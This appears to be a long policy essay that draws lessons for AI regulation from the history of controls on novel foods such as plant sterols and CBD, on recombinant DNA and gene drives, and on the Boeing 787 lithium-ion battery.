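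Unilever found from household purchase records that the main buyers were its target group, older adults in small households. Typical buyers ate less than the 20 to 25 grams of spread a day that the company recommended. At the permitted strength of 8% sterols, 20 grams of spread contains 1.6 grams of sterols, so most buyers were getting less than that each day, and probably less of the cholesterol-lowering effect. Complaints in the calls and letters Unilever received from consumers showed no unexpected pattern of illness.

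These results are fairly good evidence about exposure and weaker evidence about safety. The company was monitoring its own product. Purchase records show what a household bought but not who ate it, and people rarely call a manufacturer about an illness that develops over twenty years. Still, no laboratory test could have shown who would eat the spread. Unilever and the Commission recognised before sale that they did not know this, and they arranged for someone to collect the data.

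The original controls also became inadequate because other companies wanted to add sterols to milk, yoghurt and other foods. A person could then exceed the intended amount by combining products that were each within their limits. In 2004, new EU rules required labels to advise consumers to avoid more than 3 grams of added sterols a day, and to warn that the products might not suit pregnant or breastfeeding women or children under five. The regulator had to change the controls on the spread because of other companies' products. The same problem could arise if people made an AI model more dangerous by combining it with somebody else's tools.

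### Cannabidiol: a pause and a tolerated market

Cannabidiol (CBD) is a non-intoxicating compound from the cannabis plant. Companies sell it in oils, sweets and drinks, often suggesting that it reduces anxiety. The Commission treats CBD as a novel food, so companies need authorisation before they can legally sell it as food in the EU.

In June 2022 EFSA paused its CBD evaluations because safety data were missing, including data on the liver, the nervous system and reproduction. HempToday's *European food safety panel sets ultra-low daily limit for CBD, tightening approvals* put the backlog at roughly 200 applications in February 2026.

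Britain kept the EU's novel food law after leaving, but dealt with the same gaps differently. The Food Standards Agency (FSA), the food regulator for England, Wales and Northern Ireland, drew up a public list of CBD products that could stay on sale in England and Wales. A product qualified if it was on the market on 13 February 2020 and the agency had received an application for it by 31 March 2021 that was valid or close to valid. Companies had to withdraw everything else. The list eventually held 11,908 products, according to HBW Insight's *UK FSA Finalizes Public CBD List Comprising Almost 12,000 Products*.

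The CBD products on the Food Standards Agency's list were still unauthorised, but the agency advised local inspectors to concentrate on products that were not on it, according to its *CBD novel food applications* (2026). In the meantime, the agency relied mainly on advice to consumers. In 2020 it told healthy adults to take no more than 70 milligrams of CBD a day, and in October 2023 it cut this to 10 milligrams. Someone who followed the 2020 advice could therefore have spent more than three years taking seven times the amount the agency now considers safe.

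The agency lowered the figure after reviewing new evidence from industry, including toxicology studies that companies had submitted with their applications. So the correction came mainly from the kind of test that a company can do before sale. The conditions for staying on the list did not require companies to record who took their products, how much they took or what happened to them. Britain had thousands of products in use but no equivalent of the plant-sterol monitoring, so a regulator could learn little from their use.

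The British policy had advantages. The deadline gave companies a strong reason to apply, and the list told inspectors what was on sale and who was responsible for it. The EU's pause did not keep CBD away from Europeans. In NutraIngredients' *Regulation expert* (2025), a critic argues that EFSA's search for a "risk free guarantee" leads to illegal products and makes companies disengage. The Grocer reported that France was introducing restrictions on CBD edibles, which suggests they were being sold there. An unenforced ban can fail to protect consumers and also leave the regulator without information about what is on sale.

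It is hard to say which policy led to less harm. A fair comparison would need the number of people taking CBD in each place, their doses, and their rates of liver damage and other illnesses. Neither policy was set up to collect these data.

### CBD in 2026

EFSA has resumed its work. In an opinion adopted in September 2025 and published that November, it declined to endorse a synthetic CBD, partly because the applicants had not fully characterised the product. It reached a similar conclusion about a CBD isolate in May 2026. According to *Safety of cannabidiol isolate from Cannabis sativa L. as a novel food* (2026), EFSA could not tell which formulations the company meant to sell or whether they would contain very small particles, so it could not tell whether the company had tested the right material. Better toxicology alone would not have solved this, because the applicant first had to specify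 its product.

EFSA set a provisional safe level for cannabidiol (CBD) of 0.0275 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, or about 2 milligrams for an adult weighing 70 kilograms (*Update of the statement on safety of cannabidiol as a novel food*, 2026). It divided a reference dose by an uncertainty factor of 400 to allow for what it did not know, which implies a reference dose of 11 milligrams per kilogram. Regulators commonly use a factor of 100 with animal studies and raise it when important data are missing, so the factor of 400 probably includes an allowance for such gaps. The level applies only to food supplements that are at least 98% CBD, contain no nanoparticles and meet further conditions on production and genetic safety.

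Later in the year, EFSA published its first favourable opinion on a CBD product, from the company Chanelle McCoy. *‘Turning point’ for CBD as EFSA publishes first positive safety opinion* (Hancocks, 2026) reported that industry experts doubted whether anyone could make money from a dose of 2 milligrams and questioned whether EFSA had held this applicant to the same standard of evidence as earlier ones.

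In September 2026 FSA officials recommended the first three British authorisations. During the consultation, one applicant had submitted evidence on the level of THC, the main intoxicating compound in cannabis, in its product. The agency then proposed a higher THC limit that the company could consistently meet. Checking whether a factory can comply with a control is another way to improve that control before authorisation.

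The two regimes stood as follows in September 2026:

| | EU | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional safe intake for adults | About 2 mg a day at 70 kg | 10 mg a day |
| Groups for whom safety is not established, or whom labels would warn | Under-25s; pregnant or breastfeeding women; people on medication | Under-18s; people who are pregnant, breastfeeding or trying to conceive; people who are on medication or immunosuppressed |
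| Favourable safety assessments | 1 | 14 |
| Next step | Commission and member states decide on the first product | Ministers decide on the first three |

The FSA says both regulators considered the same adverse effects and gaps but relied on different datasets. Their limits still differ by a factor of five. Requiring developers to specify controls does not guarantee that two competent regulators will accept the same ones, even for the same molecule.

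The difference may not last. On 20 November 2026 Britain and the EU announced a deal on food rules, which is due to take effect on 1 March 2028 according to *Concerns raised over food safety in new UK-EU pact* (Grylls, 2026). The British government's guidance *Food manufacturing, processing and standards* explains that EU authorisations will replace British ones under the deal. The FSA had warned that this would include CBD unless negotiators agreed an exception. Hancocks (2026), in *The UK’s once-distinct CBD sector on course to follow Europe’s low-dose lead*, expects Britain to move towards the EU's position. A company could therefore win a British authorisation for 10 milligrams of CBD a day and lose it soon afterwards.

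### Why food is easier than AI

A company can write down a food's composition, and a laboratory can check it. The Food Standards Agency's *Cannabidiol (CBD)* guidance limits each authorisation to one ingredient, made by the same detailed methods and for exactly the uses in the authorisation. A regulator could identify an AI model just as precisely by its weights, but could not use them to predict what the model can do in the way a toxicologist can use a list of ingredients to help predict a food's effects. Developers also update their models often.

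Food also has a measurable dose, so when EFSA was unsure about CBD, it could choose a very small amount instead of refusing altogether. An AI developer can limit how many requests a user makes, but this is a poor substitute for a dose limit when one answer can cause most of the harm. For example, someone trying to break into a hospital's network may need only one working exploit. Limiting the number of users is closer to a dose limit, since it reduces the chance that any of them is malicious.

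Finally, the route of exposure to a novel food is known. Any harm falls mainly on the people who eat it, so they have a reason to read the label, and a warning to pregnant women can work as a control. The user of an AI model may be the person causing the harm, and the victim may never have heard of the model. A warning won't stop such a user, who also has a reason to look for ways around any other control.

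A list of permitted uses would suit a narrow AI product such as the eye test IDx-DR. The developer of a general-purpose model would have to list its uses in advance, although much of the model's value lies in uses that customers find themselves.

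## Genetic engineering: containment first, then release in steps

Regulators can order shops to stop selling a novel food they misjudged, but a genetically modified organism can reproduce, so it may keep spreading after its maker withdraws it. Scientists and governments have therefore generally kept new organisms in laboratories at first and released them gradually, as evidence about their effects came in.

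### The 1974 pause and the Asilomar conference

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. In a typical experiment of the 1970s, they cut open a small loop of bacterial DNA, inserted a piece of DNA from another species, and put the loop back into a bacterium, which copied the foreign DNA each time it divided. The foreign piece usually amounted to one gene or less in a bacterium with thousands of genes, according to Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut, and scientists worried that even one foreign gene might make it produce a toxin or resist antibiotics.

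Some of the researchers doing this work warned of its dangers themselves. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to stop recombinant DNA molecules from spreading. The specification rule similarly lets a developer proceed by either route, because a hazard that turns out not to exist needs no control.

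In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar Conference Center in California to decide whether to end the pause. They included 16 members of the press and four lawyers, according to *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), a draft environmental study by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* the conference's conclusion that most of the experiments should go ahead behind barriers, which should be stricter at the beginning than later.

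The participants agreed on two principles. Scientists should make containment an essential part of an experiment's design, and they should match the containment's effectiveness to the estimated risk as closely as possible. Applying the first principle to AI would also address the complaint that developers write their safety cases too late.

### Matching containment to the experiment

Berg and colleagues described four levels of containment. An inspector could check each one by walking round the laboratory. At the lowest level, staff wore coats and did not eat, drink or smoke. The next level added restricted access, a ban on sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, and safety cabinets for work that might produce a spray. Moderate-risk laboratories also needed gloves and lower air pressure than the surrounding rooms, so that air flowed in. High-risk laboratories had air locks, and people showered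 before leaving.

The conference put even more weight on biological containment, which meant using weakened bacteria and carriers of DNA that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Berg and colleagues insisted that scientists rigorously test these organisms before relying on them.

They then assigned each class of experiment to a level:

| Experiment | Recommended containment |
|---|---|
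| Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Minimal risk |
| Joining DNA from bacteria that ordinarily do not exchange genes | At least low risk |
| Putting DNA from cold-blooded vertebrates or simpler organisms into bacteria | Low risk, with the safest available host, unless the organism makes a dangerous product |
| Putting DNA from mammals or birds into bacteria | Moderate risk, with a weakened host |
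| Making an established human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics | Moderate or high risk, depending on the pathogen |
| Copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, or DNA containing toxin genes | Do not attempt yet |
| Growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that can make a harmful product | Do not attempt yet |

Mammals and birds ranked above frogs because of an educated guess that their DNA was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Berg and colleagues called the whole scheme "interim assignments", which scientists would have to revise upward or downward with experience.

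NIH turned the scheme into guidelines in June 1976 and made them stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. The guidelines defined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, with certain approved carriers. For EK2 and EK3, scientists had to weaken the strain further, for instance by making it sensitive to sunlight or dependent on nutrients scarce in nature, and send NIH data on how well it survived.

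A scientist planning an experiment could look up its class to find the required pair of levels. The guidelines also barred some experiments and prohibited anyone from deliberately releasing an organism with recombinant DNA into the environment.

NIH acknowledged in its 1976 study that confidence in the guidelines rested essentially on scientists' judgement, because there was so little experience. One reason for that confidence was that foreign genes would probably slow a bacterium's growth. NIH calculated that if a modified strain began as 90% of a population but grew 10% more slowly than its natural counterpart, it would fall to one in a million after 207 generations, or a little over a week. Most of the written critics of an earlier draft of the guidelines thought it too lax, though others thought it too strict.

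The guidelines applied only to laboratories that NIH ran or funded, though other federal agencies soon adopted them. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, several of which would have covered private industry, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Some towns acted on their own. The council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a board of residents studied the question. The board included a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business, none of whom knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions.

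### Relaxing the limits from 1978

In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. NIH took another 18 months to act on this. It held further meetings on viruses and plant diseases, published two drafts, and sent the second to more than 2,500 people.

The revised guidelines of December 1978 generally lowered the required containment and exempted the least hazardous classes of experiment altogether. They also let anyone propose further changes, which NIH would publish for comment and its advisory committee would discuss in an open meeting. NIH then amended the guidelines about every three months.

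Under the 1978 guidelines, certain experiments larger than 10 litres needed the NIH director's approval. Companies that wanted to produce human insulin, growth hormone or interferon in bulk voluntarily submitted their plans, and NIH approved them after review. In April 1980, NIH issued general containment recommendations for large-scale work. The FDA's policy on change control plans for medical AI later developed in the same way.

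By 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant DNA clones. Talbot, then a senior official at NIH, reported that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard and that scientists had "initially overestimated" the potential ones. This admission is somewhat more credible because NIH had written the limits.

### Whether the first controls were too strict

Supporters of the specification rule can cite this history as a success because scientists stated the controls in advance, most of the research continued, and NIH loosened the limits within two and a half years. Critics can reply that the controls guarded against dangers that did not exist and slowed useful work.

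The absence of accidents before 1978 does not show whether containment was needed, because it could mean either that containment worked or that there was nothing to contain. After 1978, laboratories did more experiments behind weaker barriers and still caused no known harm, which is good evidence that the first limits were stricter than those experiments needed. It is much weaker evidence about the experiments that remained under tight control, such as work with genes for potent toxins.

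The critics are probably right that the hazard was overstated, but the 1976 limits were probably still the right decision. Nobody could then rule out a dangerous strain of gut bacteria, and an escape might have been impossible to undo, while a delayed experiment could still go ahead later. The limits would be much harder to defend if NIH had kept them unchanged after the Falmouth workshop. A similar rule for AI would need its own procedure for loosening controls, and AI developers would be unlikely to accept an 18-month wait.

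The episode is also evidence against the objection that people can learn the right controls only through use. Some of the first controls were too strict, but people learned this from contained research and from studies of the bacteria themselves, and corrected the rules without first having to release the organisms to the public.

### The EU's step-by-step rule

Crops are useless if they stay in a laboratory, so they could not be contained indefinitely. The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) replaced a 1990 law on releasing genetically modified organisms. The directive is based on the concern that living organisms may reproduce, cross borders and have irreversible effects.

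Under the "step by step" principle, a developer may gradually reduce containment and increase the scale of release, but only if its evaluation of the earlier steps indicates that the next one is safe for people and the environment. A crop normally goes from the laboratory to field trials and then to the market. The developer must test it in the kinds of ecosystem that its use could affect before putting it on the market.

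The developer must carry out an environmental risk assessment before it applies for either a trial or a market release. Suppose a company has an oilseed rape plant that tolerates a herbicide. The assessment has six stages:

1. The company identifies traits that could cause harm, by comparing the plant with the unmodified version. Here, the tolerance gene might pass to related weeds. The company may not leave out a harm because it seems unlikely.
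2. It assumes that the harm will happen and works out how serious it would be. Farmers might lose a herbicide they depend on.
3. It estimates how likely the harm is, given where and how people will grow the plant. Much depends on whether wild relatives grow nearby.
4. It combines the seriousness and the likelihood into an estimate of the risk.
5. It defines measures to manage the risk, such as a minimum distance from wild relatives.
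6. It judges the overall risk with those measures in place.

Separating the second stage from the third makes it harder to dismiss a disaster as improbable. The company specifies its controls in the fifth stage. The assessment must also cover indirect and delayed effects, including those that appear only after a trial ends.

For a field trial, the company applies to the national authority of the country where it will plant the crop. Its application must include a monitoring plan and describe how it would control the plants, treat waste, repair damage and respond to an emergency. The authority has 90 days to decide, not counting time spent waiting for information, and the company may not plant without written consent. If new evidence of danger appears during the trial, the authority can suspend or end it. After the trial, the company must report what it showed about risks.

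Market release requires more because people the company does not know will grow the crop in many places. The company must submit its trial results, proposed conditions of use, a label and another monitoring plan. One country's authority assesses the application, and the other member states and the European Commission can object. If consent is granted, it covers the whole EU, within any limits it sets on use and location.

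This is close to the strongest version of the specification rule, because an outside authority must be satisfied that the release will be safe.

The developer's list may be incomplete, so the law requires companies to monitor for unforeseen effects as well as expected ones. The first consent lasts at most ten years, and to renew it a company must submit its monitoring results and any new information about risks. A member state with new evidence of danger can provisionally ban a crop before the consent expires. However, a company that applies for renewal in time can keep selling after the expiry date until the authorities decide.

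Retrieval is the weak point. The directive's preamble says only that "means should be sought" to make organisms easier to control or retrieve in the event of severe risk. A regulator can stop seed sales and use planting registers to find the fields, but if the tolerance gene has already moved into wild plants, there may be no practical way to recall it.

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, an international treaty adopted in 2000, extends some of these ideas to trade. Before the first shipment of a living modified organism intended for release into the environment, the importing country must receive notice and can refuse the shipment or set conditions. It must base its decision on a risk assessment, which it can require the exporter to carry out and pay for. Assessments are done case by case and compare the organism with its unmodified parent. Under the protocol, a lack of scientific knowledge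 does not necessarily indicate a particular level of risk or an absence of risk.

### Gene-edited plants that leave the system

European law is moving some plants out of this process. New genomic techniques can change a plant's DNA at chosen points without adding genes from species it could not breed with. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that recently developed techniques of this kind fell under the 2001 directive. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* reports that negotiators provisionally agreed on new rules in December 2025. The EU adopted them on 17 June 2026, and they will apply from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission.

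The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 plants could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. To qualify, a plant can have at most 20 modifications in each copy of its genome. Each targeted substitution or insertion can involve at most 20 nucleotides (the units of DNA), but a targeted deletion can be any length. No protein-coding sequence can have more than three of these targeted edits.

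Once the authorities confirm a plant's category 1 status, the EU's rules on genetically modified organisms no longer apply to it, so it needs no environmental risk assessment or monitoring under them, though seed labels must identify it. The developer can get this confirmation before any field trial, because the criteria concern the plant's DNA, not its behaviour outdoors.

The case for the exemption is that a conventional breeder could sell a plant with the same DNA without meeting any of these requirements. Sometimes no laboratory test can distinguish the two plants. Under the hazard test for novelty, the engineered plant is not novel if the controls on conventional crops already cover its dangers.

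The number and size of the edits measure how closely a plant resembles a conventional one, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. A single deletion could disable a gene that keeps a natural toxin low. Other EU laws partly deal with this. Ordinary food and seed rules still apply, and food from a category 1 plant may need authorisation as a novel food if its composition has changed significantly. The regulation also excludes plants from category 1 if the developer intended them to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide, however few edits they have. An AI rule that exempted models with only small changes would need similar exclusions, since a little extra training can remove a model's safeguards.

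All other plants made with these techniques fall into category 2 and still need consent, but on easier terms. The company can skip the monitoring plan if it justifies doing so, and after the first renewal the consent normally has no time limit. Applied Microbiology International describes a proposal that would also remove the time limit from consents for genetically modified micro-organisms. As in the United States after 1978, European lawmakers are loosening controls as they become more familiar with the technology. However, NIH could tighten its guidelines again while the bacteria were still in laboratories, whereas farmers may be growing an exempt plant across the continent by the time anyone finds a problem with it.

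### Gene drives

A gene drive is a genetic change built to spread through a wild population. An animal usually passes each of its two copies of a gene to about half of its offspring. In a common type of drive, the inserted gene cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it. The animal then has two copies of the drive and passes it to nearly all its offspring.

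An idealised model of the drive's spread assumes that the drive always works, carriers are as healthy as other animals, and mating is random. If *w* is the share of gene copies without the drive, a fraction *w*² of animals inherit two such copies. Only these animals pass on copies without the drive, so *w* becomes *w*² in every generation. A drive that starts at 1% of copies reaches about 28% after five generations, 72% after seven and more than 99% after nine. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at about 1%.

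Real gene drives spread less smoothly, because some animals are resistant and populations are patchy. But a mosquito generation takes only a few weeks, and a strong drive can spread even if it harms its carriers. NIH's confidence in 1976 rested partly on the expectation that escaped organisms would lose out to natural ones, whereas a gene drive is designed to spread through wild populations.

A gene drive could suppress the mosquitoes that transmit malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. It would do this by spreading through the wild population, which also makes a small trial difficult. If a team releases a few hundred mosquitoes with an effective drive near one village, their descendants may carry it to the next village and eventually across a border, turning the trial into a full release.

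The European Commission asked EFSA whether its existing guidelines for assessing genetically modified animals would also work for insects with gene drives. EFSA noted the concern that gene drives could alter ecosystems irreversibly. In *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines for the molecular characterisation* (Naegeli, Bresson and colleagues, 2020), its expert panel found the guidelines adequate as a basis but insufficient on their own. Developers would need further guidance on describing the genetic change, assessing the environmental risk and monitoring the insects after release. The Commission had not asked EFSA to write that guidance, so a developer who wanted to specify controls in 2020 did not have a complete standard to work from.

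Target Malaria, a research consortium led by Imperial College London, tried to release modified mosquitoes in steps. The consortium had worked in Burkina Faso since 2012 and released sterile modified males there in 2019. The next step was a fertile strain that produces mostly male offspring, because males do not bite. This strain had no gene drive, so the modification was expected to die out over time.

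According to Target Malaria (2025), Burkina Faso's biosafety and environmental agencies approved the release in July 2025, and an ethics committee and the communities at the field sites agreed to it. The team made one small release on 11 August. A week later the authorities told it to suspend all work, and on 22 August the research ministry announced that it had terminated the project. The ministry also said officials had sealed the facilities and would destroy the remaining samples, according to APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* (2025).

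Opponents had criticised the project for years. In a press release, the African Centre for Biodiversity (2025), a campaign group, alleged that regulators lacked capacity and experience, that the project had not complied with the Cartagena Protocol, and that it had used intimidation to obtain consent. Target Malaria says it complied with national law throughout. AFP's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025) instead presented the halt as one of several moves by the country's military rulers against foreign-backed organisations. None of these accounts reports harm from the mosquitoes, so the halt is not evidence that the release was unsafe.

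The Burkina Faso mosquito trial is better evidence about what stopping a trial requires. The government withdrew its permission eleven days after the release, which was early enough because the mosquitoes had no gene drive. If they had carried an effective drive, destroying the laboratory stock would not have stopped the mosquitoes already in the wild. Burkina Faso's six neighbours would also have been affected, whatever its government decided.

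The earlier steps, releases of sterile and male-biased mosquitoes, show how far the insects fly, how long they live and whether a team can work safely with villagers. They could not have shown how a drive behaves in a wild population, which is the main uncertainty.

### When release in steps works

Release in steps is a safe way to learn only if each step is either confined or reversible. A confined step stays within limits the developer has set, as bacteria did in a P4 laboratory. A reversible step may go further, but the developer can stop it and undo its effects. A small trial plot of maize can be both, if the company keeps it away from other maize and ploughs it up afterwards. A gene drive that spreads without limit is neither confined nor reversible. The same is true of publishing an AI model's weights for download, because the developer cannot control who copies them or take the copies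 back.

Each step must also last long enough for problems to appear. Ploughing up a field after one season does not help if the harm takes ten years to show and the crop is already on sale by then.

To restore the missing condition, some researchers have proposed gene drives that lose their power after a set number of generations, and second drives that would overwrite the first. The self-limiting drives are the more promising control because they work without anyone intervening. An overwriting drive would itself have to spread through the wild population, and it would not bring back the original genes or repair damage to the ecosystem.

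If a developer cannot make a release confined or reversible, it has to specify controls for the release's full reach before taking the first step. For a mosquito gene drive, the evidence has to come from large indoor cages, mathematical models and experience with mosquitoes that carry no drive. A government might still reasonably approve a release on that evidence, given how many people malaria kills. But it would be approving the drive's full spread, even if the team released only one box of mosquitoes.

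## The Boeing 787 battery: controls specified in advance that failed

Airlines can stop flying an aircraft within hours, so an aviation regulator can undo a mistake more easily than a regulator of living organisms. Aviation regulators also try to write controls for a new technology before passengers fly with it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote nine requirements for a new kind of battery in the Boeing 787, a long-distance airliner, about four years before the aircraft entered service. Even so, two of the batteries failed within nine days of each other in January 2013.

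### Special conditions

Before an airliner can enter service, the FAA must approve its design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer has to show that the design meets published safety standards. Under Section 21.16 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), if those standards do not adequately cover a design "because of a novel or unusual design feature", the FAA prescribes special conditions, which should make the aircraft as safe as the ordinary standards would. The criterion for prescribing special conditions is close to the hazard test for novelty.

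The FAA drafts special conditions itself, with the manufacturer's participation, and publishes them for comment, whereas the maker of a new medical device drafts the special controls for it. Special conditions apply to one aircraft design, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *What is a special condition?* A rival with the same technology gets its own set, although the FAA can reuse the wording. The FAA's conditions for the 787 battery resembled those it had adopted for the Airbus A380 a year earlier.

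The FAA had written some of its older battery rules only after accidents. When nickel-cadmium batteries became common in small aircraft, fires and failures increased, and the agency added new requirements in 1977 and 1978. With lithium-ion batteries, it tried to write the requirements before accidents happened.

### Nine conditions for the 787

In September 2004 Boeing told the FAA that it wanted the 787's two large batteries to be lithium-ion. The main battery powers selected electronics. The other starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity, mostly on the ground. Both are the same model, which weighs 28 kilograms and contains eight cells.

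FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) explains why the existing rules were inadequate. Phone manufacturers and the electric vehicle industry had already found that overcharging could make a lithium-ion cell burn or explode, and that the liquid inside some cells was flammable. These batteries were also more prone than older types to internal failures that lead to thermal runaway, a rise in temperature that sustains itself. The FAA set nine conditions:

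| | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Cells stay at safe temperatures and pressures while charging and discharging, and during all but extremely unlikely failures of the charger or monitor |
| 2 | The design rules out self-sustaining, uncontrolled rises in temperature or pressure |
| 3 | Explosive or toxic gases do not build up to hazardous levels in the aircraft |
| 4 | The installation meets the fire rules for flammable fluids, which had not previously applied to batteries |
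| 5 | Leaking corrosive fluid or gas does not cause a major failure of nearby structures or systems |
| 6 | The heat from a short circuit in the battery, or in a single cell, does not endanger the structure or essential systems |
| 7 | The charging rate is controlled automatically, with a warning and automatic disconnection if the battery overheats or fails |
| 8 | The crew gets a warning if a battery needed for safe operation has too little charge for departure |
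| 9 | Maintenance instructions cover capacity checks and the storage of spare batteries |

An inspector can check condition 7 by looking for the disconnection system and testing it. But condition 2 states an outcome and leaves the manufacturer to work out which controls would achieve it.

The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, asked the FAA to make clear that a battery fire was unacceptable in any situation. The FAA replied that its rules and conditions were intended to prevent such fires, and it issued the conditions as proposed.

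### How Boeing showed compliance

Boeing hired the French company Thales to design part of the electrical system, and Thales hired GS Yuasa of Japan to design and make the batteries. Boeing and the FAA agreed on a certification plan that listed the tests and analyses Boeing would use to show compliance. The FAA approved the relevant version of the plan in January 2007, three months before it published a draft of the special conditions, although it had been discussing those conditions with Boeing since at least 2006.

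The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, later reconstructed the process in *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014). Boeing's safety assessment had identified two hazards. The first was a battery releasing smoke and fire, which could destroy the aircraft and so had to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The second was a cell venting gas or liquid without fire, for which Boeing set a limit of once in 10 million flight hours.

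Boeing concluded that only overcharging could cause a fire, and it required several protections against overcharging. It accepted that a short circuit inside a cell could cause venting, but assumed that the venting would not spread to other cells. Much of the evidence for this assumption came from a test in November 2006, when GS Yuasa drove a steel nail into one cell of a development battery. The cell released smoke, and its neighbours became warmer but did not vent.

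Boeing also predicted that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. GS Yuasa had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use and knew of no failures among them. If cells run for a total of *T* hours without a failure, the 95% upper limit on their failure rate is roughly 3/*T*. That limit applies only to cells used in the same way, and the NTSB found no documented analysis comparing the industrial cells' workload and surroundings with those on an aircraft, where the air pressure changes on every flight.

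### Two failures in nine days

On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. A mechanic saw two small flames at the battery for the auxiliary power unit and could not put them out. The passengers had already left, but one firefighter was slightly hurt. Boeing had expected the ventilation system to remove any smoke, but the system's valves lost power when the failed battery shut down the auxiliary power unit, the aircraft's only source of electricity at the time.

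On 16 January the main battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 flying over Japan. The pilots made an emergency landing, and four passengers had minor injuries from the evacuation.

By then the world's fifty 787s in service had flown 51,662 hours. At the predicted rate, the expected number of venting incidents was λ = 51,662 ÷ 10,000,000, or about 0.005. If failures are independent, the chance of two or more incidents is about λ²/2, or one in 75,000. Two incidents are therefore enough to reject the predicted rate, though too few to measure the true one.

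After the Boston fire, the FAA announced a review of the 787 but let it keep flying. After the second failure, the two Japanese airlines stopped their 787 flights. The FAA grounded the American aircraft the same day with an emergency order, later published as *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2013), and other countries followed.

The fleet's grounding is weak evidence for specifying controls in advance, because the FAA could have issued the order without any special conditions. Grounding the fleet was practical because there were only fifty aircraft and regulators knew who operated them. An AI company has similar control over a model on its own servers, as in the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

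### The mistake in certification

The NTSB concluded that a short circuit inside one cell of the Boston battery had caused thermal runaway, which then spread to the other cells. It could not determine why the cell had short-circuited. Investigators who visited GS Yuasa's factory saw that the manufacturing process could leave wrinkles and stray particles in cells. French investigators objected that nobody had found such particles in the burned battery. Japanese investigators could not pinpoint the cause of the second failure either, according to FlightGlobal.

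The NTSB was more certain about the certification. It blamed Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of an internal short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing. As written, condition 2 covered thermal runaway from any cause, and condition 6 named short circuits in individual cells. But the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) reports that Boeing and FAA representatives testified they had thought condition 2 applied only to failures that produced both smoke and fire. They had also believed that only overcharging could cause an uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure. The certification plan therefore did not require Boeing to force a cell into thermal runaway and see whether it spread.

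The 2006 nail test was poor evidence that it would not. GS Yuasa had run it once, at a mild temperature, on a battery that was not electrically grounded as it would be on the aircraft. After the failures, American and Japanese investigators repeated the test under other conditions:

| Tester | Battery grounded? | Temperature | Did thermal runaway spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | About 10–15°C | No |
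| NTSB | Yes, by a single wire | 11–14°C | No |
| NTSB | No | 70°C | Yes, to all cells |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | No | 30°C | No |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | Yes | 30°C | Yes |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | Yes | 70°C | Yes |

The 70°C tests were at the battery's maximum operating temperature, so they were not unreasonably harsh. With only one test under each set of conditions, the results cannot show exactly how much heat or grounding matters, but they show that the original result did not hold for all of the battery's permitted uses.

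Condition 1 required "safe" cell temperatures, but aviation standards gave no method for deciding what was safe. Boeing chose the same 70°C maximum that it used for nickel-cadmium batteries. The NTSB's tests suggested that the cells began to heat themselves at about 62°C. French investigators replied that the test instrument could not reliably detect such slow heating, and that its readings became meaningful only at 85°C. An outsider who confirmed that a battery stayed below 70°C would therefore still not know whether that limit was low enough.

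### Warnings before the first flight

Boeing and the FAA could have learned about the danger without putting the battery into service. By 2000, researchers working on electric cars for the US Department of Energy had found that an internal short circuit could cause thermal runaway, and that the runaway could spread through a battery. The NTSB thinks the FAA might have required the missing test if it had consulted such experts.

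The 787 programme itself also had a warning in November 2006, the month of the nail test, when a development battery caught fire at the company designing its charger. Investigators suspected an internal short circuit followed by overcharging of at least one other cell. GS Yuasa and Thales responded by adding equipment to interrupt charging in an emergency. This strengthened the protection against overcharging, but not against a short circuit that spread without overcharging.

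These warnings are evidence against the claim that people can learn the right controls only through use. But engineers learned from the failures in service that the predicted rate was badly wrong, which a few laboratory tests might not have revealed.

### A redesign for an unknown cause

Boeing had to fix the battery without knowing why the cells had short-circuited. It narrowed the possible causes to four or five and designed controls at three levels, according to the House Subcommittee on Aviation's *Lessons Learned From the Boeing 787 Incidents* (2013). Changes to the cells and the charging system made a short circuit less likely. More insulation between the cells made it harder for a failure to spread. Boeing also put the whole battery in a sealed steel enclosure with a titanium duct that carried gases out of the aircraft.

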